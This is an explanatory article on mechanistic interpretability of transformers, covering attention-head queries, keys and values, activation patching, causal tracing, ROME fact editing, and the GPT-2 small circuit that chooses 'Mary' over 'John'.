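# Explaining a model's behaviour by layer, by attention head, and by queries, keys and values

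## Which parts of a transformer can an explanation name?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a neural network, as well as its outputs, to learn how the network computes those outputs. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the type of network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. When a model does something regularly, researchers look for the parts of the network that produce the behaviour. They can point to a whole layer, to a smaller part such as an attention head (a unit inside a layer that moves information between words), or to particular directions in the vectors that a head works with.

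*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied a behaviour that shows the difference. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

One can explain why GPT-2 small favours "Mary" over "John" by naming a layer, naming heads, or describing what a head does with its inputs. The model has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, and the attention part of layer 9 adds something at the last word that favours "Mary". Within that layer, the effect comes chiefly from heads 9.6 and 9.9, and head 10.0 in the next layer does the same job. At the last word, each of these heads forms a query, a vector that determines which earlier words it draws on. Four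 heads in layers 7 and 8 have already added information about the repeated name, which steers the query away from "John" and so towards "Mary". The head then carries that name's identity to the last word, where the model makes its prediction.

These explanations are compatible but differ in resolution, which is the size of the parts they name. The parts range from whole layers to single heads to directions in a head's queries, keys and values. A researcher who looks only at larger parts can miss opposing effects inside them. For example, head 10.0 pushes towards "Mary" while head 10.7, in the same layer, pushes against it, so measuring what layer 10 as a whole adds to the answer would show only their net effect.

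### The residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks each one up in a table of vectors. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, which is the running vector at each token position. Every layer adds its output to this vector.

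Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads (twelve in GPT-2 small), and heads are the only components that move information from one token position to another. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and applies a non-linear function to the vector there. Write $x_i^{(\ell)}$ for the stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $\ell$, $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ for the output of head $h$ at that position, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ for the output of the MLP. The layer's update is then

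$$x_i^{(\ell+1)} = x_i^{(\ell)} + \sum_{h=1}^{12} a_i^{(\ell,h)} + m_i^{(\ell)}.$$

The heads all work from the same incoming stream, and the MLP works from the stream after the heads have added to it.

Textbooks and code usually join the results of the twelve heads end to end into one long vector and multiply it by a single output matrix, which makes the heads' results seem to mix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the matrix can be cut into twelve blocks, one for each head. Multiplying each head's vector by its own block and adding up the products gives exactly the same result. Joining the vectors only makes the computation faster. Researchers can speak of the output of a single head, such as head 9.9, only because the two calculations are equivalent.

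Because every layer applies the update, the stream at any depth is the exact sum of the token's embedding, its position vector, and the output of each earlier component (Wang, 2026, *The Communication Map of a Transformer*). The model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, then converts the logits into probabilities. Because multiplication distributes over a sum, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" also splits into shares, one from each of the 144 heads and twelve MLPs, plus a share from the embeddings.

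These shares have two limitations. First, the model applies layer normalisation before each component reads the stream and again before the unembedding, rescaling the vector by an amount that depends on the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues fold the rest of this operation into the neighbouring weights, but the rescaling factor remains and varies from input to input. The second, more serious limitation is that the shares measure only direct contributions. The four heads in layers 7 and 8 matter because they change what heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 do later, and a head can do that while directly adding almost nothing to the final difference. Adding up the shares doesn't reveal this kind of effect, so to find it one has to change something inside the model and see what happens.

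An explanation in terms of attention heads leaves out many other components the model relies on. Wang and colleagues knocked out MLPs in GPT-2 small by replacing their output with an average that carries no information about the particular names. The model still did well on the task when they knocked out any one MLP except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first.

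### Queries, keys and values

For each position, an attention head uses four matrices of learned weights to compute how much to take from each earlier position and what to take. Three of them turn the 768 numbers of the stream into vectors of length $d_h$, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The query matrix $W_Q$ produces a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the position that receives information (the destination). The key matrix $W_K$ and the value matrix $W_V$ produce a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position that might supply it (the sources). The output matrix $W_O$ turns the result back into a vector of 768 numbers.

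The attention score measures how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$, which is 8 in GPT-2 small, keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The head then applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights for each destination are positive and add up to one:

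$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}.$$

The sum runs only over positions up to $i$, because the model may not draw on later tokens. The weights $A_{ij}$ make up the attention pattern. (Usage varies: Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the name "attention score" to the matrix after the softmax. Here a score always comes before the softmax and a pattern after it.) Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to their weights and writes the result to the stream:

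$$a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, let $d_h = 4$, so the divisor is 2, and let the query be $(2, 1, 0, 1)$. There are three sources.

| Source | Key | Dot product with query | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
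| 2 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0, 1, 10) |

The weights are $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, each divided by their sum, 11.11. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives $(0.67, 0.24, 1.00, 0.90)$, which $W_O$ turns into an update to the stream.

The fourth number of that output, 0.90, comes entirely from source 3, which has the smallest weight but a large value in that position. The attention pattern alone would therefore give a poor idea of what this head writes. The third number is 1.00 because all three values have 1 in that position, and no change to the pattern could alter it. Suppose the key at source 1 changes so that its dot product with the query falls from 4 to 0. The weights become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the output becomes $(0.21, 0.58, 1.00, 2.12)$. Because the weights must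 add up to one, those on sources 2 and 3 more than double even though nothing about those sources has changed.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

In the formulas, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through their product $W_{QK}$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through $W_{OV}$. Applying the same rotation to the queries and keys in their 64-dimensional space leaves the scores unchanged, so the seventeenth number in a query has no meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat a head as two combined matrices. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes from those positions.

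"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" justifies separating where a head attends from what information it moves with a thought experiment. The model is run twice, the second time with its attention patterns fixed to those saved from the first run. If the model has only attention layers, and ignoring layer normalisation, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because the only non-linearity was in computing the attention patterns.

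The split also limits what a head can do. For example, a head in a one-layer model that helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" attends from "in" and from "at" back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit has no access to the word the head attends from, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. They are good evidence for the decomposition, because someone who watched only the outputs would have no reason to expect them.

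Researchers can also test an OV circuit directly. To check that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's $W_{OV}$, as if the head had attended only to that name. They then converted the result into logits. The name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

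Both combined matrices are 768 by 768, but their rank, the number of independent directions a matrix can produce, is at most 64. This is because $W_V$ reduces the stream to 64 numbers, and $W_O$ computes its output from only those 64. Likewise, the query and the key are each reduced to 64 numbers before the head takes their dot product. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that, in a numerical check on GPT-2 small, all the query, key, value and output matrices had rank exactly 64, although some heads rely much more on some of those directions than on others.

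Therefore, 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions have no effect on the values a given head computes, except through layer normalisation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) likewise concludes that a head reads from and writes to only a small subspace. This is why it makes sense to ask which directions a head responds to, and it also affects what one can conclude from finding information in the stream.

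*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. A finding about a key in such a model therefore concerns the whole group. Most current models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, whereas GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream. The rotation puts a matrix between $W_Q^{\top}$ and $W_K$ that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so there is a different $W_{QK}$ for each distance, but the OV circuit keeps the same form.

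### Activation patching

Activation patching is the usual way to find out which components a behaviour depends on. It replaces an activation (any intermediate value) in one run of the model with its value from another run and measures the change in output. The two runs use prompts that differ in a single respect. The clean prompt might be the sentence above, with the answer "Mary", and the corrupted prompt might end "Mary gave a drink to", which makes the answer "John". Researchers save the activations from one run, then overwrite a chosen activation in the other with its saved value. The model recomputes everything that comes after.

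Wang and colleagues copied the outputs of the four heads in layers 7 and 8 from sentences in which the two names had exchanged roles into runs on the original sentences. On average, the logit of the right name was 3.55 higher than that of the wrong one before the patch and 3.16 lower after it. Patching four of the model's 144 heads was enough to make it prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

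That patch corrupted an otherwise clean run. One can also go the other way and restore a clean activation in a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these noising and denoising, and they stress that the two are not mirror images. Restoring tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Corrupting tests whether it is necessary to keep the behaviour going. Their illustration is a component C that depends on two others, A and B:

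| How C depends on A and B | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both | No effect: B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| C needs either one | The behaviour returns | No effect: B is still intact |

A researcher who patches single components in only one direction will therefore miss some that matter. The "either one" case does occur in practice. When Wang and colleagues knocked out heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. This is called self-repair, where later components make up for one that a researcher has removed.

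Showing that one component is sufficient for a behaviour also doesn't rule out a role for others. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", but only because the restored value already includes the effect of the head's copying.

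What patching finds also depends on how the two runs differ. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks which country Joe Biden leads, patching finds components that tell the two leaders apart, but not components that make the answer a country, since those behave alike in both runs. The runs can differ even when the text is the same. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompt with and without an extra vector added to the model's internal state, and patched head outputs in both directions between the two runs.

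Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the result with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Components add to logits, so this measure captures each one's partial contribution. Probabilities distort these contributions, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Accuracy is worse for exploration, because it ignores any effect too small to change the top answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer, such as head 10.7. Its weakness is that it rises when the wrong answer's logit falls relative to the right one's, for any reason. A patch that only damages a corrupted run tends to flatten the model's preferences,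 which can look like partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately guards against this mistake.

Researchers often express the result as a fraction: the patched value minus the corrupted value, divided by the clean value minus the corrupted value. If the clean run scores 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 0, the patch has recovered half the behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that the fraction becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted runs score nearly the same, and that it can exceed 1 or fall below 0.

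Patching works at any resolution. It can replace the entire residual stream at one layer and position, as in the causal tracing of stored facts, or the output of a single head, or only that head's query, key or value. Path patching is narrower and replaces only the effect that one component has on another. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large parts and moving to smaller ones. A positive result at any of these sizes is a localisation, meaning that an intervention at that place changes the behaviour, but it does not explain how that part of the model works.

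### Information that a model holds and information that it uses

Probing is a different method from patching, though their results are easy to confuse. A researcher records activations on many inputs and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the input from them, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe does better than chance on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property, though the model may never use it.

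A probe is quite likely to find information in the residual stream that a given head does not use, because what a component writes stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, and each head reads only a small part of what is there. Suppose a probe finds a property along a direction that lies entirely within the 704 dimensions that a certain head's value matrix ignores. Even if the probe were always right, that head could not carry the property anywhere. Barez and colleagues therefore count probing as mechanistic evidence only when an intervention backs it up.

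Zou and colleagues added a vector at one of ten positions and asked the model which position it was. They could suppress the model's reports of a position by resetting one group of heads to their values from a run without the vector, even while another group of heads was supplying the location. A probe for the location might well have succeeded on those runs, though the model reported no change.

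Patching, by contrast, shows that the model uses something that differs between the two runs at the patched location. But the patch carries over every difference there at once, so the researcher cannot tell from the result which ones mattered.

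## What is learned by locating a behaviour in a layer?

Patching the whole residual stream at one layer is a coarse intervention, best known for its use in studying how models recall facts. GPT-2 XL, a larger, 48-layer relative of GPT-2 small, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find where in the model that association comes from, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a form of activation patching called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The traces pointed to the middle layers, and the researchers then changed factual associations by editing weights there. Others have since disputed whether the location explains why the edits work, and the dispute bears on any finding that places a behaviour in a layer.

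### Causal tracing

Tracing a fact takes three runs on the same prompt.

- In the clean run, the researchers save the residual stream at every token and layer.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the model loses much of its information about the subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
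- In the restoration run, they add the noise again but overwrite the stream at one token and one layer with its clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Two differences in the probability of the right answer summarise the result:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

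The total effect is the damage from the noise, and the indirect effect is how much of that damage one restored state undoes. Repeating the restoration run for every token and layer gives a map of where a clean state helps. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. A large recovery shows that restoring a state is sufficient to bring back some of the answer, but not that the model needs that state.

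Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from about 27% to about 8%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. States at the last token of the prompt had strong effects in the final layers, as expected, because the model reads its prediction from there. The new finding was that states at the last token of the subject ("le" in "Needle") also had strong effects in the middle layers. Restoring the stream there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, a little under half the drop.

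The position makes sense because GPT-2 XL processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the last token of a name is the first one where the whole name is available. There are exceptions, such as when the model recalls who makes "Windows Media Player". The decisive states are then at "Windows", and the last words matter little.

Layer 15 is the peak of an average curve, and some facts peak at other layers. If one picks the most effective layer for each fact, restoring the last subject token there raises the probability to 19.5%, a recovery of about 11 points.

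### What the choice of window does

Restoring the stream at layer 15 brings back everything the earlier layers wrote at that token. To separate MLPs from attention, Meng and colleagues restored only the outputs of one kind of component. Restoring a single MLP or a single layer's attention had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring ten MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten layers of attention recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

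The MLP peak comes from the window centred on layer 17, which covers layers 13 to 22. A plot puts the value at layer 17, but the experiment can't show that the MLP in layer 17 contributes more than the one in layer 13, or even that all ten contribute. A wide window gives a clear signal but doesn't identify which layer or layers produced it.

The window's size can also shift the apparent location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, with windows of different sizes. Recovery grew as the windows widened, but a window near either end of the model has fewer layers to restore. With a width of ten, the window labelled "layer 1" covers only layers 1 to 5, while the one labelled "layer 5" covers layers 1 to 10 and so has an advantage. When Hase and colleagues narrowed the window, the peaks for many facts moved towards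 the first and last layers. Two studies may therefore report different peak layers only because they used different windows.

### Cutting the path through the MLPs

A clean state might help because later MLPs process it, or because it already contains what later heads need. To distinguish these cases, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at a given layer of the last subject token, but held the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. The clean state could still affect the answer through attention and the stream itself, but not through those MLPs.

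With the MLP outputs held fixed, restoring a low layer had little effect, while restoring a higher layer worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no such change. So the stream at the low layers contains information about the subject that is of little use until the middle MLPs have processed it, and these MLPs have done most of that processing by the higher layers.

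This is better evidence than the peak in the average trace, because it distinguishes a state that still needs processing from one that the model only has to pass on. But the procedure freezes all the MLPs at that token together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. The frozen MLPs also keep producing the output they gave for a garbled name, which may itself push the model towards a wrong answer.

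Meng and colleagues inferred that middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and write out facts about it, and that attention in later layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact.

### Editing a fact where tracing finds it

To test this idea, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a non-linear function, turns the stream at a token into a vector $k$, and the second, $W$, turns $k$ into the MLP's output $v = Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that returns the value $v$ for the key $k$. (These keys and values have nothing to do with those of attention heads.)

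Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME first finds the key $k_*$ that the MLP computes at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over texts with different random openings. It then searches by gradient descent for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it there. Finally it changes the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

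The matrix $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, and the method is designed to keep that change small.

In a test on 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one almost every time, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best at the 18th layer, close to the peak in the traces. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLPs they had traced store the facts.

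### Does tracing predict which edits work?

In that comparison, the layers with the highest average tracing effect were also good layers to edit on average. Hase and colleagues asked whether the same holds for individual facts. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, a fact with a strong trace at layer 6 should be easier to overwrite there than a fact with a weak trace at layer 6.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each with a window of five MLPs. They then used ROME to insert a false answer, separately at each of nine layers. They measured success mainly by how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers.

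In the same study, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages need some care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict, and knowing the layer may largely amount to knowing whether it was the last one. But the high scores can't fully explain why tracing added so little. The layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in ROME's success on rephrased prompts, which left much more to predict, and tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, with wider windows, and for 74 facts whose traces had a sharp peak in a few layers.

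### Are tracing and editing about different questions?

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing a fact and editing it answer different questions. Tracing is used to find where the model carries information about the fact, while editing requires a place where a change will alter the answer, and there may be many such places. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

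They also tried making the editing task more like tracing, to see whether the results of the two would then agree. For prompts such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", they compared five tasks, each with four editing methods. The last column gives the largest increase in explained variation from adding tracing, across the four methods.

| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim | Added by tracing (percentage points) |
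|---|---|---|---|
| Inject an error | Normal | Raise "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Reverse the trace | Normal | Raise the model's answer under noise | 1.5 |
| Erase the fact | Normal | Lower "Spain" | 0.3 |
| Amplify the fact | Normal | Raise "Spain" | 1.1 |
| Force the fact | Noisy | Raise "Spain" | 3.2 |

The match was best for the task closest to tracing, which has the same noisy input and the same aim. This fits their interpretation, but 3.2 points is still very little, so the difference in task explains only a small part of the mismatch. If any edit depends on where the model stores a fact, erasing the fact should, but tracing was almost useless for that task.

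ROME's procedure may explain this. The search for $v_*$ runs with the rest of the model in place, so it finds an output that yields "Paris" despite whatever the other layers contribute. The edit can therefore work by outweighing "Seattle", without removing it from where the model stores it. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) converted GPT-2 XL's stream at each layer into logits for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, "South" (for South Africa) became the top token at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 that changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. The model seems to process the inserted fact differently from the one it learned in training. For this prompt, tracing would have led to an edit at layer 7, which gave similar results. This is only one example, but it is what one would expect if the edit overrides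 the old fact.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives stronger evidence that a successful edit reveals little about where a behaviour is located. Wang and Veitch studied truthful answers in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to choose 16 heads, then added a fixed vector to the heads' outputs. This made answers more truthful, and worked much better than the same kind of edit at 16 random heads. But when they optimised the edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and nearly as well as training without any restriction to particular heads. An optimised edit to a single head was just as effective at five of 24 randomly sampled heads, none of which had high probe accuracy. The chosen heads' apparent advantage came from using a weak edit. ROME also optimises what it writes, so its success in the middle layers is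 weak evidence that the facts were already there.

Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of MLPs at the last subject token, and that ROME works better there than at other tokens. But they object to using tracing to choose the layer to edit.

### Tracing and editing in newer models

Results since then are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words step by step and can attend to words on both sides. In two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, tracing again pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. Across groups of four layers, the rank correlation between average tracing effect and average edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

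In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edits kept working over a much wider range. Unreliable tracing probably does not explain this difference, because two other methods, one based on gradients and one on zeroing MLP outputs, each had a rank correlation of 0.98 with tracing in that model. The pattern is closer to Hase and colleagues' proposal that recall depends mostly on some layers but an edit can succeed in many more. The 0.98 in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues' −0.13, because Park and Jo compared layers, using averages over facts, while Hase and colleagues compared facts at a single layer. Tracing can therefore identify a good range of layers to edit without helping to predict which facts will be easy to edit there.

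Other work has found tracing useful for that broader choice. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and words with higher tracing effects gave better and more specific edits. But the benefit can be small. In a test on Gemma 3, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers. The traced layers scored less than half a point higher on three measures, about four points higher on a fourth, and about two points lower on a fifth.

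Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, repeated the original experiments on Gemma-2-2B, including the ten-layer windows and the severed path. They chose to edit layers 3 to 10, where the effects of severing the MLPs and severing attention differed most. They also measured edits directly in eight candidate bands of layers, and they cite Hase and colleagues' result as a limitation of their method. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so a ten-layer window covers more than a third of the model, compared with about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, and therefore locates an effect less precisely.

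The peak can also move. When Benz and colleagues reworded a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location, the traced layer in GPT-2 XL varied between 12, 16 and 20. They tried only a handful of prompts, but a study with one wording per fact would miss such changes. Further training can also shift the peak. *Moir* (2026) reports that the average peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

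### What the layer leaves undetermined

Each layer of GPT-2 XL has an MLP and 25 attention heads, so a window of ten layers includes 250 heads. The 1.6 points for attention at the last subject token are the combined effect of all 250, and could hide heads that have opposing effects, as heads 10.0 and 10.7 do in GPT-2 small. Knowing which head is responsible may not matter for choosing where to intervene, but explaining the mechanism requires identifying it.

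The trace also doesn't show what the component reads. The noise disrupts everything about the subject at once, and the restored state brings it all back at once. Meng and colleagues found that when GPT-2 XL predicts where Madame de Montesson died, it seems to rely mainly on the title "Madame". The layer alone doesn't show whether a model remembers where she died or guesses from a French title. The noise also leaves the words "is in downtown" intact, so the trace shows little about how the model uses them to retrieve the Space Needle's city rather than, for instance, its height.

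Finally, the layer where a patch works may not have computed anything. Suppose an MLP in layer 5 writes "Seattle" at the last subject token and a head in layer 30 reads it. Restoring the stream at any layer in between would bring back the answer, even though those layers only pass the information on. The same ambiguity arises when researchers add a concept's vector at one layer after another to see where the model can report it. The extreme case is a single-token subject, where all the noise is in one embedding. Restoring the stream at that token before the first layer then recovers the whole clean run, although no layer has computed anything yet.

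## How is one attention head shown to matter, and what gives it a role?

A patch to one attention head replaces only what that head adds to the residual stream, not the whole stream. Once researchers know roughly which layers matter, they usually patch the heads one by one. In GPT-2 small, a full sweep takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts and gives every head a score.

A high score only identifies which head matters. Establishing the head's causal role also requires finding out what it reads, what it writes and which later components use the result. Wang and colleagues tried to do this for every head that helps GPT-2 small choose "Mary" over "John". Their work also showed why testing heads one at a time can be misleading.

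### What a head's score depends on

A researcher can replace a head's output before it is multiplied by the output matrix $W_O$, when it has 64 numbers in GPT-2 small, or afterwards, when it has 768. The choice makes no difference if the patch replaces the entire output, because $W_O$ is a fixed linear map. Other choices do affect which heads score highest.

Whether a head appears to matter can depend on which token positions are patched. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* patches each head at all positions at once, while Zou and colleagues patched heads only at the last token of the prompt. A sweep at the last token would miss a head whose output matters only at an earlier token, such as the second "John", even if the model can't do the task without that head.

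Which heads show up also depends on the corrupted prompt. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the clean prompt has the names in the order John, Mary, John, so the answer is "Mary", the second name. If the corrupted order is John, Mary, Mary, the answer becomes "John", the first name, which changes both its identity and its position. If the corrupted order is Mary, John, Mary, the answer also becomes "John", but it is still the second name. A head that carries only the position of the answer would show up with John, Mary, Mary but not with Mary, John, Mary.

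*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares two ways of corrupting the repeated name: swapping it for the other name, or adding noise to its embedding, as in causal tracing. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, each method detected six of 13 heads from the main groups in Wang and colleagues' account, but not the same six. Swapping found one of the three heads that copy "Mary", and noise found none. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although other evidence suggests it helps. That head normally attends from the second "John" to the first, and this attention largely disappeared when noise corrupted the embedding.

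The heads detected also depended on the metric. When the names were swapped, measuring probability revealed only one of the two main heads that work against the right answer, while measuring the logit difference revealed both.

### Direct and indirect effects

A head can raise the logit of "Mary" by writing in that direction itself, or by changing what later components write. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish three quantities:

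- The total effect is the change in the output when one replaces a component's output and lets the model recompute everything after it.
- The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output.
- The indirect effect is the change when later components respond to the replacement, but the component's own contribution to the final stream stays the same.

(These are not the same as the total and indirect effects in causal tracing.)

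Suppose a patch changes a head's output at the last token from $a$ to $a'$. Its direct effect on the logit difference is

$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot (a' - a)}{\sigma},$$

where $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the vectors that the unembedding uses for the two names, and $\sigma$ is the scaling factor of the final normalisation in the original run. A head's output at any earlier token has no direct effect, because the model reads its prediction from the last one.

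Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which isolates one component's effect on another, for this task. To find out how head 8.6 affects the query of head 9.9, for example, one does the following:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a comparison sentence, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again with head 8.6's output from the comparison sentence. Hold every other head at its original output, but let the MLPs and normalisation recompute.
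3. Save the query that head 9.9 would compute from the altered stream.
4. Run the original sentence once more with no heads held fixed, and overwrite only head 9.9's query with the saved one. Everything after that recomputes.
5. Compare the logit difference with its original value, and average the change over many pairs of sentences.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route from head 8.6 to head 9.9 that passes through another head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so a "direct" path here is broader than a direct effect as McGrath and colleagues define it. The receiver can also be the final residual stream, and the procedure then measures how a head affects the logits through routes that avoid other heads.

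### The circuit for "Mary" and "John"

Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. The comparison sentences used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This removes the repeated name but keeps the grammar. They used path patching to find the heads that affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They found 26 heads in seven groups.

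| Group | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after first "John" | First "John" | Records which word came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Word after first "John" | Gives the same signal by another route |
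| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last word | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last word | "Mary" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last word | "Mary" | Pushes against "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last word | Varies | Helps supply "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

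Patching the path from each head to the logits greatly reduced the logit difference for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. On average, these heads gave "Mary" an attention weight of 0.59. The more weight a head gave to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. The heads also passed the copying test on their OV circuits, so the evidence is good both for where they attend and for what they write.

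The same patch raised the logit difference for heads 10.7 and 11.10. These negative heads attend to names, as the name movers do, but write in the opposite direction of the names they attend to. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, they passed the copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its training loss when it is wrong.

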